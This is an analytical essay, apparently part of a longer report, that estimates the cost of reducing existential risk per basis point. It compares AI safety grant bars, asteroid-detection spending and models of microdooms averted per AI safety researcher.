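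Karnofsky agreed that the best method in theory would be to estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant, perhaps as a reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. But none of the attempts he had made or seen produced recommendations that he trusted over informal judgement. His is the most direct account of how the largest funder set its bar, and it explains why the bar has no price per basis point. The bar also means little to outsiders, because "tier 4" is defined by particular grants that the investigators know. Readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the list, and several grantees offered to have their own tiers made public. One commenter suspected that the tiers were only accurate to within one place either way, which would make the division between funded and unfunded grants less certain.

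### What the Long-Term Future Fund's next dollar buys

In a 2023 post, Zhang and Caleb Parikh gave donors more detail about the Long-Term Future Fund's marginal grants. The fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average score passes a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. In the year to March 2023, the fund approved 263 of 878 applications, granting about $9.1 million in total.

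Zhang and Parikh combined real grant applications into fictional ones to show what else the fund would support as its budget for the next six months increased.

| Six-month budget | A grant the fund might add at this level |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year's stipend for a computer scientist to look for new failure modes in advanced models ($55,000) |
| $1 million | A year's stipend for a researcher with a new approach to interpreting models ($120,000) |
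| $5 million | A Spanish translation of a blog series about the importance of this century ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | A project-management workshop for staff at longtermist organisations ($10,000) |
| $10 million | A student's trip to present a paper that the managers do not think especially important ($2,000) |

The $5 million budget corresponds to the threshold of 2.5 and the $7.5 million budget to the old threshold of 2.0. Returning to the old threshold would have cost more than the fund had ever spent in six months, because applications had become more numerous and better. Donations were also unusually low at the time. The fund does not try to save money from one year to the next, so its threshold depends heavily on recent donations, whereas Open Philanthropy can smooth its spending over decades.

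The scores do not convert into basis points. Managers mainly want to know whether an application will pass, and they score less carefully when the answer is obvious. Nobody can say whether a grant that scores 2.9 removes 10% more risk per dollar than one that scores 2.0, or ten times more. The Long-Term Future Fund's later list, *The grant decision boundary*, describes nine fictionalised grants at or just below the threshold. They range from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on how predictable AI systems are. A donor can decide whether those look worth funding, but the list includes no estimate of how much risk any of them removes.

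### Bars in other units

Open Philanthropy has published numerical bars for its work on global health and wellbeing. According to Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, its early benchmark was cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, at a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. Open Philanthropy now measures benefits against giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A bar of 1,000x means that each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to that person, or that a grant must buy each year of healthy life for $100 or less.

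This bar has moved much as last-dollar reasoning predicts. It was about 1,000x in 2022–23 and rose to about 2,100x in late 2023, after assets fell and staff found better opportunities. By December 2025 Good Ventures' assets had grown by roughly half, but Coefficient Giving lowered the bar only to 2,000x, partly because new programmes had found more good grants (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025).

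Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) halved the bar to 1,000x, mainly because Coefficient Giving expected much more money in future from Good Ventures and others. It warned that this money might never arrive, since it depends on the price of some very volatile assets. The change follows the commenter's 2022 rule, under which the bar falls as soon as the funder expects to be richer. GiveWell (2026) likewise says it may lower its bar when it expects more funding, and by May it had lowered it from 8 to 6 times its own benchmark.

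If only people alive now count, the health bar implies a price for reducing existential risk. On Sempere's assumptions, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 32 million years of life, worth $3.2 billion at $100 per year of life. Coefficient Giving's published bars don't include this conversion, and counting future generations would raise the price.

| Bar or benchmark | Last published level | Unit |
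|---|---|---|
| Zhang's proposal | $100 million to $1 billion | Cost per basis point |
| Cotra's conservative estimate | $20 billion | Cost per basis point |
| Open Philanthropy, longtermist grants | Tier 4, and some of tier 5 (2023) | Rank among past grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2.9 (2023) | Managers' average score |
| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | 1,000x (2026) | Multiple of $1 to someone earning $50,000 |
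| GiveWell | 6x (2026) | Multiple of its own benchmark |

Only Zhang's range and Cotra's estimate are in units of existential risk, and no large funder has said it uses either as a rule for AI grants.

### A billion dollars a year, and too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that commitments for the year were on track to exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

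In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had said that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time creating new organisations. The letter also gives a narrower total for the technical AI safety team alone, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the acceleration. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it expects a large amount of new philanthropic money. Both should lower the bar. In 2023 it was planning to make its longtermist money last at least 20 years. If the critical period is much shorter, it has fewer future grants to save for. If other donors arrive soon, they can pay for some of those grants.

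Coefficient Giving's 2026 posts give no figure for the AI bar, so how far it has fallen is unknown. The closest is a comment on a May hiring post, in which a Coefficient Giving grantmaker mentions an "ROI bar on the current margin" (return on investment) without giving its level.

The same post stresses that staff time is scarcer than money. A new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. The September post also names staff time as the main limit, but adds that Coefficient Giving will keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones. Some years earlier, projects were scarcer than money. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that millions of dollars were available for one kind of AI policy group, but that years of searching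 had turned up only a few opportunities above the bar.

A commenter on the hiring post, who sometimes makes grants for another AI safety funder, doubted that staff time could be the obstacle. He named five well-known organisations that could use an extra $10 million and asked why nobody sent it. The grantmaker gave four reasons an organisation can have a funding gap. Some want a wider mix of funders. Others could use more money, but not at returns above the bar. The other two reasons come down to staff time: some organisations received a grant recently, and staff cannot check every few months whether they need more, while others are waiting in the queue for a renewal.

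When staff time is the limit, a funder has to weigh the hours a grant takes as well as how the grant compares with its last dollar. A grantmaker who moves $30 million to $100 million in a 2,000-hour year moves $15,000 to $50,000 an hour. Ten hours spent on a $50,000 stipend could have moved $150,000 to $500,000 elsewhere. The stipend might remove more risk per dollar than anything else on the list and still be a poor use of those ten hours. So if Coefficient Giving doesn't fund a small project, that is weak evidence that the project falls below the bar.

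### What tripled spending does to marginal cost

Without a published figure, one can still ask how the cost of the next basis point should change as spending grows. A common assumption is logarithmic returns, which some models also apply to the number of researchers. If each doubling of annual spending *S* removes the same *k* basis points, then the total removed is *k* × log₂(*S*), up to a constant, and the cost of the next basis point is

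*marginal cost = 0.69 × S ÷ k*

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Marginal cost rises in proportion to spending. If spending triples, the next basis point costs three times as much, whatever the value of *k*. The table applies this to Coefficient Giving's totals, with $1 billion for 2026 and an invented *k* of 10 basis points.

| Year | Spending | Cost of the next basis point | Average cost of the basis points added since the year before |
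|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $11.6 million | |
| 2025 | $351 million | $24.3 million | $17.2 million |
| 2026 | $1 billion | $69.3 million | $43.0 million |

The dollar costs depend entirely on the invented *k*, but the ratios between them do not. In this model, the next basis point cost nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and six times as much as in 2024. A funder with a limit of $50 million per basis point would have stopped at about $720 million in 2026, even though the average cost per basis point of the extra spending looks acceptable.

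The modeled rise is probably too high, because returns depend on the whole field's spending. If other funders spent a steady $500 million a year, the field's total would have grown from $851 million to $1.5 billion, and marginal cost would have risen by about 76%. The value of *k* can also change. According to the chief executive's letter, better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable by early 2025, and the main limits had become funding and talent rather than a lack of useful research directions. If *k* had nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, the next basis point would have cost no more than before.

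The curve also assumes that a funder makes its best grants first. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants were far above the bar but became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or, in effect, incubated an organisation. Grants to such projects in 2026 could remove more risk per dollar than the grants it made when its budget was a sixth of the size.

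## Asteroid detection as a yardstick

The funding curves in the last section depend on how much risk each doubling of spending removes, which nobody has measured. Asteroids are one of the few extinction risks for which records supply many of the formula's inputs. Past impacts show roughly how often objects of each size strike the Earth, and search costs are public. The search can also be finished, and once astronomers have tracked nearly every large asteroid and found none on course for Earth, they know that the chance of one hitting this century is lower than the long-run average.

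Astronomers can sometimes tell within weeks whether an asteroid is a threat. In January 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1%, which obliged NASA to notify the rest of the US government. By the end of February, further observations had reduced that estimate to almost nothing.

### The price of the Spaceguard Survey

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill used asteroid detection to argue that a society can predictably improve the far future. They took several of their inputs from Newberry's technical report *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021).

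NASA began the Spaceguard Survey of asteroids near the Earth's orbit in 1996. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of those at least 1 kilometre across. For those of 10 kilometres or more, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, it had found every one over 99% of the sky. The price of the risk it removed follows in four steps:

1. An asteroid of 10 kilometres or more hits the Earth about once in 150 million years, so the chance in any one century is 1 in 1.5 million.
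2. If such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk is 6.7 in a billion.
3. If advance warning lets people cut that risk by 5%, by deflecting the asteroid or stocking bunkers with food, the survey removes 0.33 in a billion.
4. That is 3.3 millionths of a basis point for $71 million, or about $21 trillion per basis point.

Greaves and MacAskill give the result as a reduction of at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100, which rounds the price to $20 trillion. The impact rate and the cost come from records, but the 1% and the 5% are assumptions, and Newberry calls the 5% a placeholder. He left it rough partly because the evidence is poor and partly because discussing deflection in detail could spread dangerous knowledge.

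Greaves and MacAskill still count the survey as cost-effective at $21 trillion per basis point, because they multiply the risk removed by the number of future people. On their lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ people, $100 saves 0.05 lives, twice as many as it would if spent on malaria nets. Newberry includes later spending and puts the total cost of the search at $600 million. That raises the cost to $180 trillion per basis point and lowers the benefit to about 0.006 lives per $100, well below the figure for nets. Both totals are imperfect for this purpose, because the smaller one may leave out some costs, as Newberry warns, and the larger one includes years when astronomers were also looking for much smaller asteroids.

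The survey lowered the estimated chance of a 10-kilometre impact in the next hundred years from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. Nearly all of that drop came from learning that the asteroids astronomers tracked were already going to miss the Earth. A survey protects people only if it finds an asteroid that will hit and somebody then does something about it. Counting the whole drop as risk removed would make the survey look about 20 times as effective as it was.

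### The cost of finishing the search

Newberry estimates that finding any remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most $1.2 billion. That is 17 times the first $71 million, and only a hundredth of the original risk is left to remove. With the same 1% and 5%, the price is about $36 quadrillion per basis point, roughly 1,700 times the price for the first $71 million. Under logarithmic returns, it would have risen only about eighteenfold. The rise is steeper here because a survey has a finite number of asteroids to find, so almost no risk is left to remove once it is nearly complete.

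Newberry's own estimate for this remaining work is just under $1,800 per life saved, compared with $18,000 for the work already done. But he reads the 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction, whereas Greaves and MacAskill read it as the chance of a collision. He also assumes that finding the asteroid averts the whole loss. Restoring the 1% and the 5% multiplies the cost by 2,000, to about $3.6 million per life.

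### Matheny's complete defence

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, had earlier put the cost of a hypothetical system that would both find and deflect dangerous asteroids at $20 billion. He assumed that it would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction over the coming century. The system would therefore remove half a microdoom, at $4 trillion per basis point. Matheny expressed the result as $2.50 per year of life saved, assuming that a population of 10 billion would otherwise continue for 1.6 million years.

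Matheny's price is within a factor of about five of Greaves and MacAskill's, but only because two large differences in the inputs happen to largely offset each other. His system removes 1,500 times as much risk as the survey, mainly because he treats a large impact as certain extinction, and it costs 280 times as much.

AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) used asteroid defence as a stand-in for the cost of reducing AI risk. It combined Matheny's 50% success rate with a 2010 report's figure of $250 million a year for surveys and a deflection test, and got a "scaled cost" of $58.1 billion for a 0.01% reduction. That is an annual cost from 2015 to 2100, so the total for the 0.01% reduction is about $5 trillion before discounting.

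| Estimate | Cost | Microdooms removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, survey to 2012 | $71 million | 0.00033 | $21 trillion |
| Newberry, including later spending | $600 million | 0.00033 | $180 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, remaining asteroids | $1.2 billion | 0.0000033 | $36 quadrillion |
| Matheny, detection and deflection | $20 billion | 0.5 | $4 trillion |
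| AI Impacts, detection and deflection | $21.5 billion | 0.43 | $5 trillion |

### Asteroid spending against a funding bar

These prices are all estimated costs. At Zhang's funding bar of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk, removing all of Ord's one-in-a-million asteroid risk would be worth only $1 million to $10 million.

Actual budgets are far larger. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the programme that pays for ground-based searches had $41 million for 2025 alone. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA is building to find the asteroids that ground telescopes miss, has a baseline cost of $1.6 billion. Even if it removed all of the risk Ord estimates, which is far too generous an assumption, it would cost $160 billion per basis point, 160 times the top of Zhang's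 range.

Zhang's $1 million is a high estimate, because Ord's figure also covers comets. Ord's estimate for the 10-kilometre asteroids that might remain is the 1 in 150 million given above. Removing that risk would be worth less than $7,000 at $100 million per basis point, even if every such impact caused extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, the $71 million survey was worth about $330.

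The surveys can still be worth the public money spent on them. They mostly protect against smaller, more frequent impacts. In 2013, an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. Newberry estimates a cost of $31,600 per life saved for impacts by objects 1 to 10 kilometres across, which he assumes would kill 1.9 billion people. Governments commonly value a life at around $9 million.

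The astronomer Martin Rees went further and said that it was worth spending $1 billion a year on protection from asteroids. Boslough (2019), a physicist who studies impact risk, reconstructs this figure from a billion deaths once every few million years, a value of several million dollars per life, and the loss of a decade of world output. Rees was asking how much protection is worth, while Zhang was asking how much to spend on it from a limited budget when other risks are cheaper to reduce. A telescope can be worth its cost by Rees's standard and still cost thousands of times too much by Zhang's. Boslough (2016) adds that the insurance approach starts to break down for human extinction, because one could argue that the value of what would be lost is infinite.

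### Warning without deflection

Detection reduces risk only if somebody can act on the warning. The Darden School of Business's *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection* quotes one of its researchers as saying that people could do little to stop an impact with less than a year's notice.

NASA demonstrated one method of deflection in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger companion by about 33 minutes. DART was part of a programme that cost $324.5 million, according to Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022). Hera, a European probe, reached the pair in November 2026. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports that Hera's first images show the collision flattened one face of Dimorphos with a crater as wide as the asteroid.

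A 10-kilometre asteroid has about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, which is 151 metres across. DART is therefore good evidence that people could deflect an object that threatens a city or a country, but weak evidence that they could deflect one that threatens everybody. AI Impacts notes that deflecting the largest objects may be impossible with current technology. In that case, the 5% has to come mostly from bunkers and food stores.

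The extinction threshold is no more certain. AI Impacts thought a 10-kilometre impact would probably end humanity. Newberry finds no scientific consensus that it would, since people live in many different environments and have technology that might help some of them survive. The next table holds the $71 million cost and the measured impact rate fixed and varies only the two guesses.

| Chance that impact causes extinction | Share of that risk averted by warning | Cost per basis point |
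|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | $21 trillion |
| 1% | 50% | $2.1 trillion |
| 100% | 5% | $213 billion |
| 100% | 50% | $21 billion |
| 100% | 100% | $10.7 billion |

Varying the guesses changes the estimate by a factor of 2,000, but no combination brings it within Zhang's range. The impact rate limits how much risk there is to remove, which sets a minimum cost per basis point. Even without knowing anything about deflection, we can therefore conclude that finding 10-kilometre asteroids was not a cheap way to reduce risk.

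### The asteroids still to find

Astronomers now mostly have smaller objects left to find. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. As of April 2025 NASA had found about 45%, up from 24% in 2014. Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society told ABC News that the obstacle has been a lack of telescopes sensitive enough to see them (*Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, the European count was 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, and discoveries for the year were running a few hundred behind 2025.

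NEO Surveyor should speed this up. The mission must find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids above 140 metres within five years and aims to find 90% within twelve. Funding constraints raised its baseline cost from $1 billion and moved the planned launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists no overrun since then on development costs of $1.23 billion. In October 2026 NASA (2026) was still assembling the spacecraft and had just readied its sunshade.

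An asteroid of 140 metres can devastate a region but not end humanity, so very little of the $1.6 billion goes toward reducing extinction risk. Comets are a more likely source of extinction risk that the surveys have missed. Newberry thinks the remaining risk of a catastrophic impact may be about as large from comets as from asteroids. But comets spend most of their orbits far from the Sun, where telescopes can hardly detect them, so he expects searching for them to cost considerably more per unit of risk.

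### From asteroids to AI

AI safety is priced at $10 million or $100 million per basis point and asteroid detection at $21 trillion, but that gap alone is no reason to think the AI figures are unrealistic. A 10% risk from AI is 150,000 times the chance of a 10-kilometre impact in an average century, so a $71 million AI programme would only have to remove one part in 150,000 of that risk to match the best case in the table above, a perfect survey followed by certain deflection. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI, $10 billion per basis point, is about 2,000 times lower than their figure for the asteroid survey, although they assume an AI risk of only 0.1%.

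The comparison suggests that if the risk from AI is anywhere near what many forecasters think, work on it can be very ineffective and still remove more risk per dollar than asteroid surveys do. This conclusion depends on the risk estimate, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to derive one. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million would not consider AI work better value than asteroid surveys.

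Asteroid detection can't provide the other missing number, the share of the risk that a given sum removes. AI Impacts hoped that unprecedented technical projects on a global scale might have broadly similar costs, but its own results count against this. Its estimates for asteroid defence and two responses to climate change ranged from $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year for the same 0.01%, so the answer depends largely on which project is used as the proxy.

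Looking for asteroids also cannot make an impact more likely, whereas AI safety research might raise the risk, because developers sometimes respond to it by building systems they would otherwise have held back. Some ways of reducing AI risk, such as an agreement between developers not to race, might cost society very little. AI Impacts also points out that its asteroid figure is for a complete solution, including the expensive final part, whereas early money in a neglected field should achieve more per dollar.

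That last point was a fair reason in 2016 to expect AI safety to be cheaper than asteroid detection. It is a weaker reason now that one funder alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in a year. Astronomers could tell when they had run out of cheap opportunities because they could estimate how many large asteroids were left to find. AI safety funders have no comparable estimate, so they could run out of cheap opportunities without noticing.

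## Microdooms averted per AI safety researcher

In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum used a rough count of the people already working on AI safety to estimate how much existential risk one more career in the field removes. The author built three models, called them "extremely naive and simple", and started each with a field of 350 people.

| Model | What the author assumed | Microdooms per person |
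|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points of risk, with the same amount from each doubling | 49 |
| Linear | Growth from 350 to 10,000 people would remove 10 points, in equal steps | 10 |
| Pareto | The 350 have already removed 10 points, and a tenth of them did nine-tenths of it | Median 31, mean 286 |

The models' results differ by a factor of almost 30, although the totals the author put into them differ only by a factor of two. Most of the gap comes from how each model divides its total among people.

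### The logarithmic model

This model has three inputs: the current workforce *n*, an "ideal" workforce *N*, and the absolute reduction *A* that the ideal workforce would achieve compared with having nobody. If every doubling removes the same amount of risk, and the count starts at one person, then *n* people remove

*R(n) = A × ln(n) ÷ ln(N)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. When *n* reaches *N*, this equals *A*, as it should. The slope of the curve gives the effect of one more person:

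*risk removed by the next person ≈ A ÷ (n × ln N)*

The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.51, so the author's inputs give 0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.51), or 49.6 microdooms. Calculating R(351) − R(350) directly gives nearly the same number. The published 49 is slightly lower, perhaps because the author used ln(1 + *n*), which starts at zero for an empty field and gives 49.4.

Doubling *A* doubles the answer and doubling *n* halves it, but changing *N* has little effect. If the ideal workforce were 10 million instead of 100,000, the next person would still avert 35 microdooms. Together, the author's choices of *A* and *N* amount to assuming that each doubling of the workforce removes 1.2 percentage points of risk.

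The assumption has some odd consequences. Going from one person to 100,000 takes five tenfold steps, and each step removes 4 points. The first ten people therefore remove as much risk as the last 90,000. The 350 people at work in 2023 had already removed 10.2 of the 20 points, so the author's condition that AI risk exceeds 20% has to describe a world in which nobody works on safety. (If the 20 points were all still to come, between 350 people and 100,000, the next person would avert 101 microdooms.)

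Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a respectable argument that returns to research are roughly logarithmic. He imagines a field with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and is mostly unrelated to the benefit of solving them. About as many problems take 100 days as take ten, so if researchers solve the easiest first, the harder group takes ten times as much work and yields roughly the same benefit. Returns stay close to logarithmic even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one of his examples, with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, a fivefold increase in resources cuts the marginal return to a quarter, whereas a strict logarithmic rule would cut it to a fifth.

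Cotton-Barratt also says the approximation can fail, including at the beginning and end of a field. A field of 350 people may well be near its beginning. Doubling spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million could not have brought a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. If AI safety is like that, the first few hundred researchers did much less than 10 points' worth of good, and the next few thousand could do more than the curve implies.

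### Equal steps, or a few stars

In the linear model, 9,650 additional people remove 10 percentage points of risk, and each of them, from the 351st person to the 10,000th, removes the same 10.4 microdooms. The same growth would remove only 5.8 points on the logarithmic curve, which attributes more of the benefit to people who join early. The linear model is therefore more optimistic about expanding the field, but it gives a much lower figure for the next person to join.

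The Pareto model divides up work already done. Ten points shared among 350 people is 286 microdooms each, and that division produces the mean whatever shape the distribution has. The author then assumes that impact is very unequal:

| Percentile of researchers | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th | 14 |
| 30th | 20 |
| 50th | 31 |
| 70th | 61 |
| 80th | 106 |
| 90th | 269 |

The mean is higher than the 90th percentile because researchers above that percentile have nearly all the impact. If the top 35 researchers account for nine of the ten points, they average about 2,570 microdooms each, and the other 315 average 32. A researcher at the 90th percentile is at the bottom of the top group. Almost nobody in the field has an impact close to the mean of 286, so it does not describe a typical researcher.

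The published percentiles don't quite match the stated rule. A Pareto curve on which the top tenth has exactly 90% of the impact, with the same mean, has a median of 25 and a 90th percentile of 118. The published numbers fit a curve with a tail so heavy that its theoretical mean is infinite, and the mean stays at 286 only because the author fixed the total in advance. For most researchers, the discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the field has removed 10 percentage points of risk or none.

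One reader rightly found it strange that these percentiles do not depend on the ideal size of the field, and thought an extra person should matter less if the field needed 10 million people than if it needed 100,000. The model contains no diminishing returns, so it gives an average for past work, which is nearly six times the logarithmic model's marginal figure for a field of the same size. The model is also hard to reconcile with the argument for logarithmic returns, since Cotton-Barratt explicitly excludes fields in which one discovery is far more valuable than the next.

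For a hiring decision, the median is probably a better guide than the mean. If organisations can spot strong candidates at all, they hire the most promising first, so someone hired only because of an extra grant comes from further down the distribution. How much further depends on how well organisations can judge candidates. Hiring tests predict job performance only moderately well, and some of the field's fellowships receive thousands of applications per cohort, so some future top researchers are surely among those rejected.

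### How many people work on AI safety

The logarithmic result is inversely proportional to *n*, so an accurate headcount matters more here than almost anywhere else in the subject. The author's estimate of 350 researchers was reasonable at the time. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised an earlier estimate of 300 full-time equivalents to 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. The result is 87 microdooms at the low end of that interval and 17 at the high end.

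*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 people, organisation by organisation, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. For a field of that size, the logarithmic model gives 0.20 ÷ (1,100 × 11.51), or 16 microdooms per added career, a third of the original figure.

The count is less precise than it looks in the tables. The analyst found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. One organisation is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where the list has 10, and pointed out that the method misses several Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without saying so in their job titles. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence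 said the list overcounts its staff, because perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed work on the relevant risks. The Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher expected undercounting to outweigh overcounting, and that seems right.

Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest part of the field to count. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) relies on a tally of 373 people, which had no clear definition of a safety role. The 2025 list has about 110 people at the large AI companies. Using 373 instead would bring the field to roughly 1,360 people and the result to 13 microdooms.

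Nobody appears to have published a comparable organisation-by-organisation count for 2026. The closest figure is a rougher one from 80,000 Hours, whose *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand". That figure covers more than the risk of AI systems seizing power, so the field it describes is not strictly the same. The field is growing fast on any definition, though. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish technical AI safety fellowships during 2026, and if even half of them stay in the field, they will roughly double the 2025 count.

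| Workforce | Where the number comes from | Microdooms per added person |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | The 2023 models | 50 |
| 400 | Hilton | 43 |
| 600 | 2025 count, technical staff only | 29 |
| 1,100 | 2025 count | 16 |
| 1,540 | 2025 count plus one year's growth at 40% | 11 |
| 3,000 | One reading of "a few thousand" | 5.8 |

The 40% is the yearly growth implied by the same analyst's counts of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Taken literally, the model also implies that growth from 350 people to 1,100 removed 2 percentage points of existential risk, which may be true but can't be confirmed by observation.

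Today's headcount may be the wrong one to use. A commenter on the 2023 models expected the field to keep growing, partly because scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun to speak up about the risk. If so, someone who joins now will spend most of their career in a much larger field. If a field of 1,100 grows by 40% a year for ten years, and each of those years matters equally, the newcomer's average effect falls from 16 microdooms to about 4.5. If the earlier years matter most, the figure stays closer to 16.

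### From careers to years and dollars

To turn microdooms per career into a price, one needs a career length and an annual cost. Suppose a career lasts ten years and costs $200,000 a year, including salary, computing and a share of the office. Then it costs $2 million, and the models give these prices:

| Estimate | Microdooms per career | Per researcher-year | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
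| Logarithmic, 350 people | 49 | 4.9 | $4.1 million |
| Linear, 350 people | 10 | 1.0 | $20 million |
| Pareto, median | 31 | 3.1 | $6.5 million |
| Pareto, mean | 286 | 28.6 | $0.7 million |
| Logarithmic, 1,100 people | 16 | 1.6 | $12.5 million |
| Logarithmic, 3,000 people | 5.8 | 0.6 | $34.5 million |

Zhang's funding bar starts at $100 million per basis point of risk removed, or $1 million per microdoom, so a career with an estimated cost of $2 million meets it by averting two microdooms. In a field of 1,100 researchers, this requires that an ideal workforce could remove 2.5 percentage points of risk. The author assumed 20, so a funder can be eight times as pessimistic about what safety research can achieve and still want to pay for another researcher.

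The $200,000 is an assumption, and some employers pay far more. METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000 in the summer of 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Paying that salary for ten years, with no overheads, raises the 1,100-person price to $31 million per basis point. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money it needed and wanted to grow to many times its current 35 people, but could not find the people. Where that is true, the dollar figures measure what a researcher costs once found, and another million dollars alone may not add any researchers.

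Career length is a bigger problem than salary because the models don't account for time. An added person averts 16 microdooms whether they stay three years or forty, so averting one basis point of risk costs $3.75 million with three-year careers and $50 million with forty-year careers. This makes people who leave early look like the better investment. It also gives a lower cost to someone who expects dangerous AI within three years, and so counts only three years of salary, even though they have no reason to think the work will go better.

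One fix is to apply the logarithm to all the research done so far instead of to the number of people. In a field that grows at a steady rate, the total work to date is roughly the headcount divided by the growth rate. For 1,100 people and growth of 21% to 40% a year, that is 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years. If each doubling of that total still removes 1.2 points, one more researcher-year averts three to five microdooms, at a price of $4 million to $7 million per basis point. That is about half the ten-year-career price or less, so counting total research instead of people changes the answer by a factor of two or three under the same assumption about doublings.

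### Inputs that give less than one microdoom

The author concluded that every model points to one microdoom averted per additional professional "at the very least". This is true by a wide margin with the author's own inputs, but reasonable changes to those inputs can bring an estimate below one microdoom.

In the logarithmic model, one more researcher averts less than one microdoom when *A* is less than *n* × ln *N* millionths. That threshold is 0.4 percentage points for a field of 350 people, 1.3 for 1,100 and 3.5 for 3,000. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two of the better-known sceptics about AI takeover, put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. On their view, a perfect workforce of 100,000 could remove at most one percentage point of risk, so the next person to join a field of 1,100 averts no more than 0.8 microdooms.

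| Model | Changed inputs | Microdooms per added person |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1,100 people, AI risk of 1%, all of it removable | 0.8 |
| Logarithmic | 350 people, AI risk of 0.1%, all of it removable | 0.25 |
| Linear | 5 points, spread over growth to 100,000 people | 0.5 |
| Pareto, median | The field has so far removed 0.3 points | 0.9 |
| Logarithmic | 3,000 people, 5 points removable, 30% of the work additional | 0.4 |

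The last row is the most damaging because its assumptions are not sceptical. It combines a plausible estimate of the current headcount, a quarter of the author's total effect, and the 30% that a student's career estimate kept after allowing for an equally good candidate who might have filled the job. Someone could accept all three, think AI risk is well above 20%, and still get less than half a microdoom. At $2 million per career, that is around $460 million per basis point, which is still within Zhang's range. The claim of one microdoom "at the very least" is therefore false as a general statement, but a funder using Zhang's range would not have to stop hiring because of it.

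### Work that would have happened anyway

None of the three models includes a term for contingency, the chance that the work would not have happened without the researcher. One commenter criticized the estimates using three categories from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*: significance, contingency and longevity. The commenter argued that most research has little significance, judging by how few citations most papers get, that somebody else would have produced some of it a little later, and that a typical paper loses its influence soon after publication. The Pareto model already partly accounts for significance, but contingency and longevity are reasons to lower every estimate.

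Suppose a researcher finds a better way to catch an AI system lying two years before another team would have found it. The researcher deserves credit for whatever risk the method removes in those two years. That may be close to nothing unless a dangerous system appears in that time, in which case the head start may be decisive.

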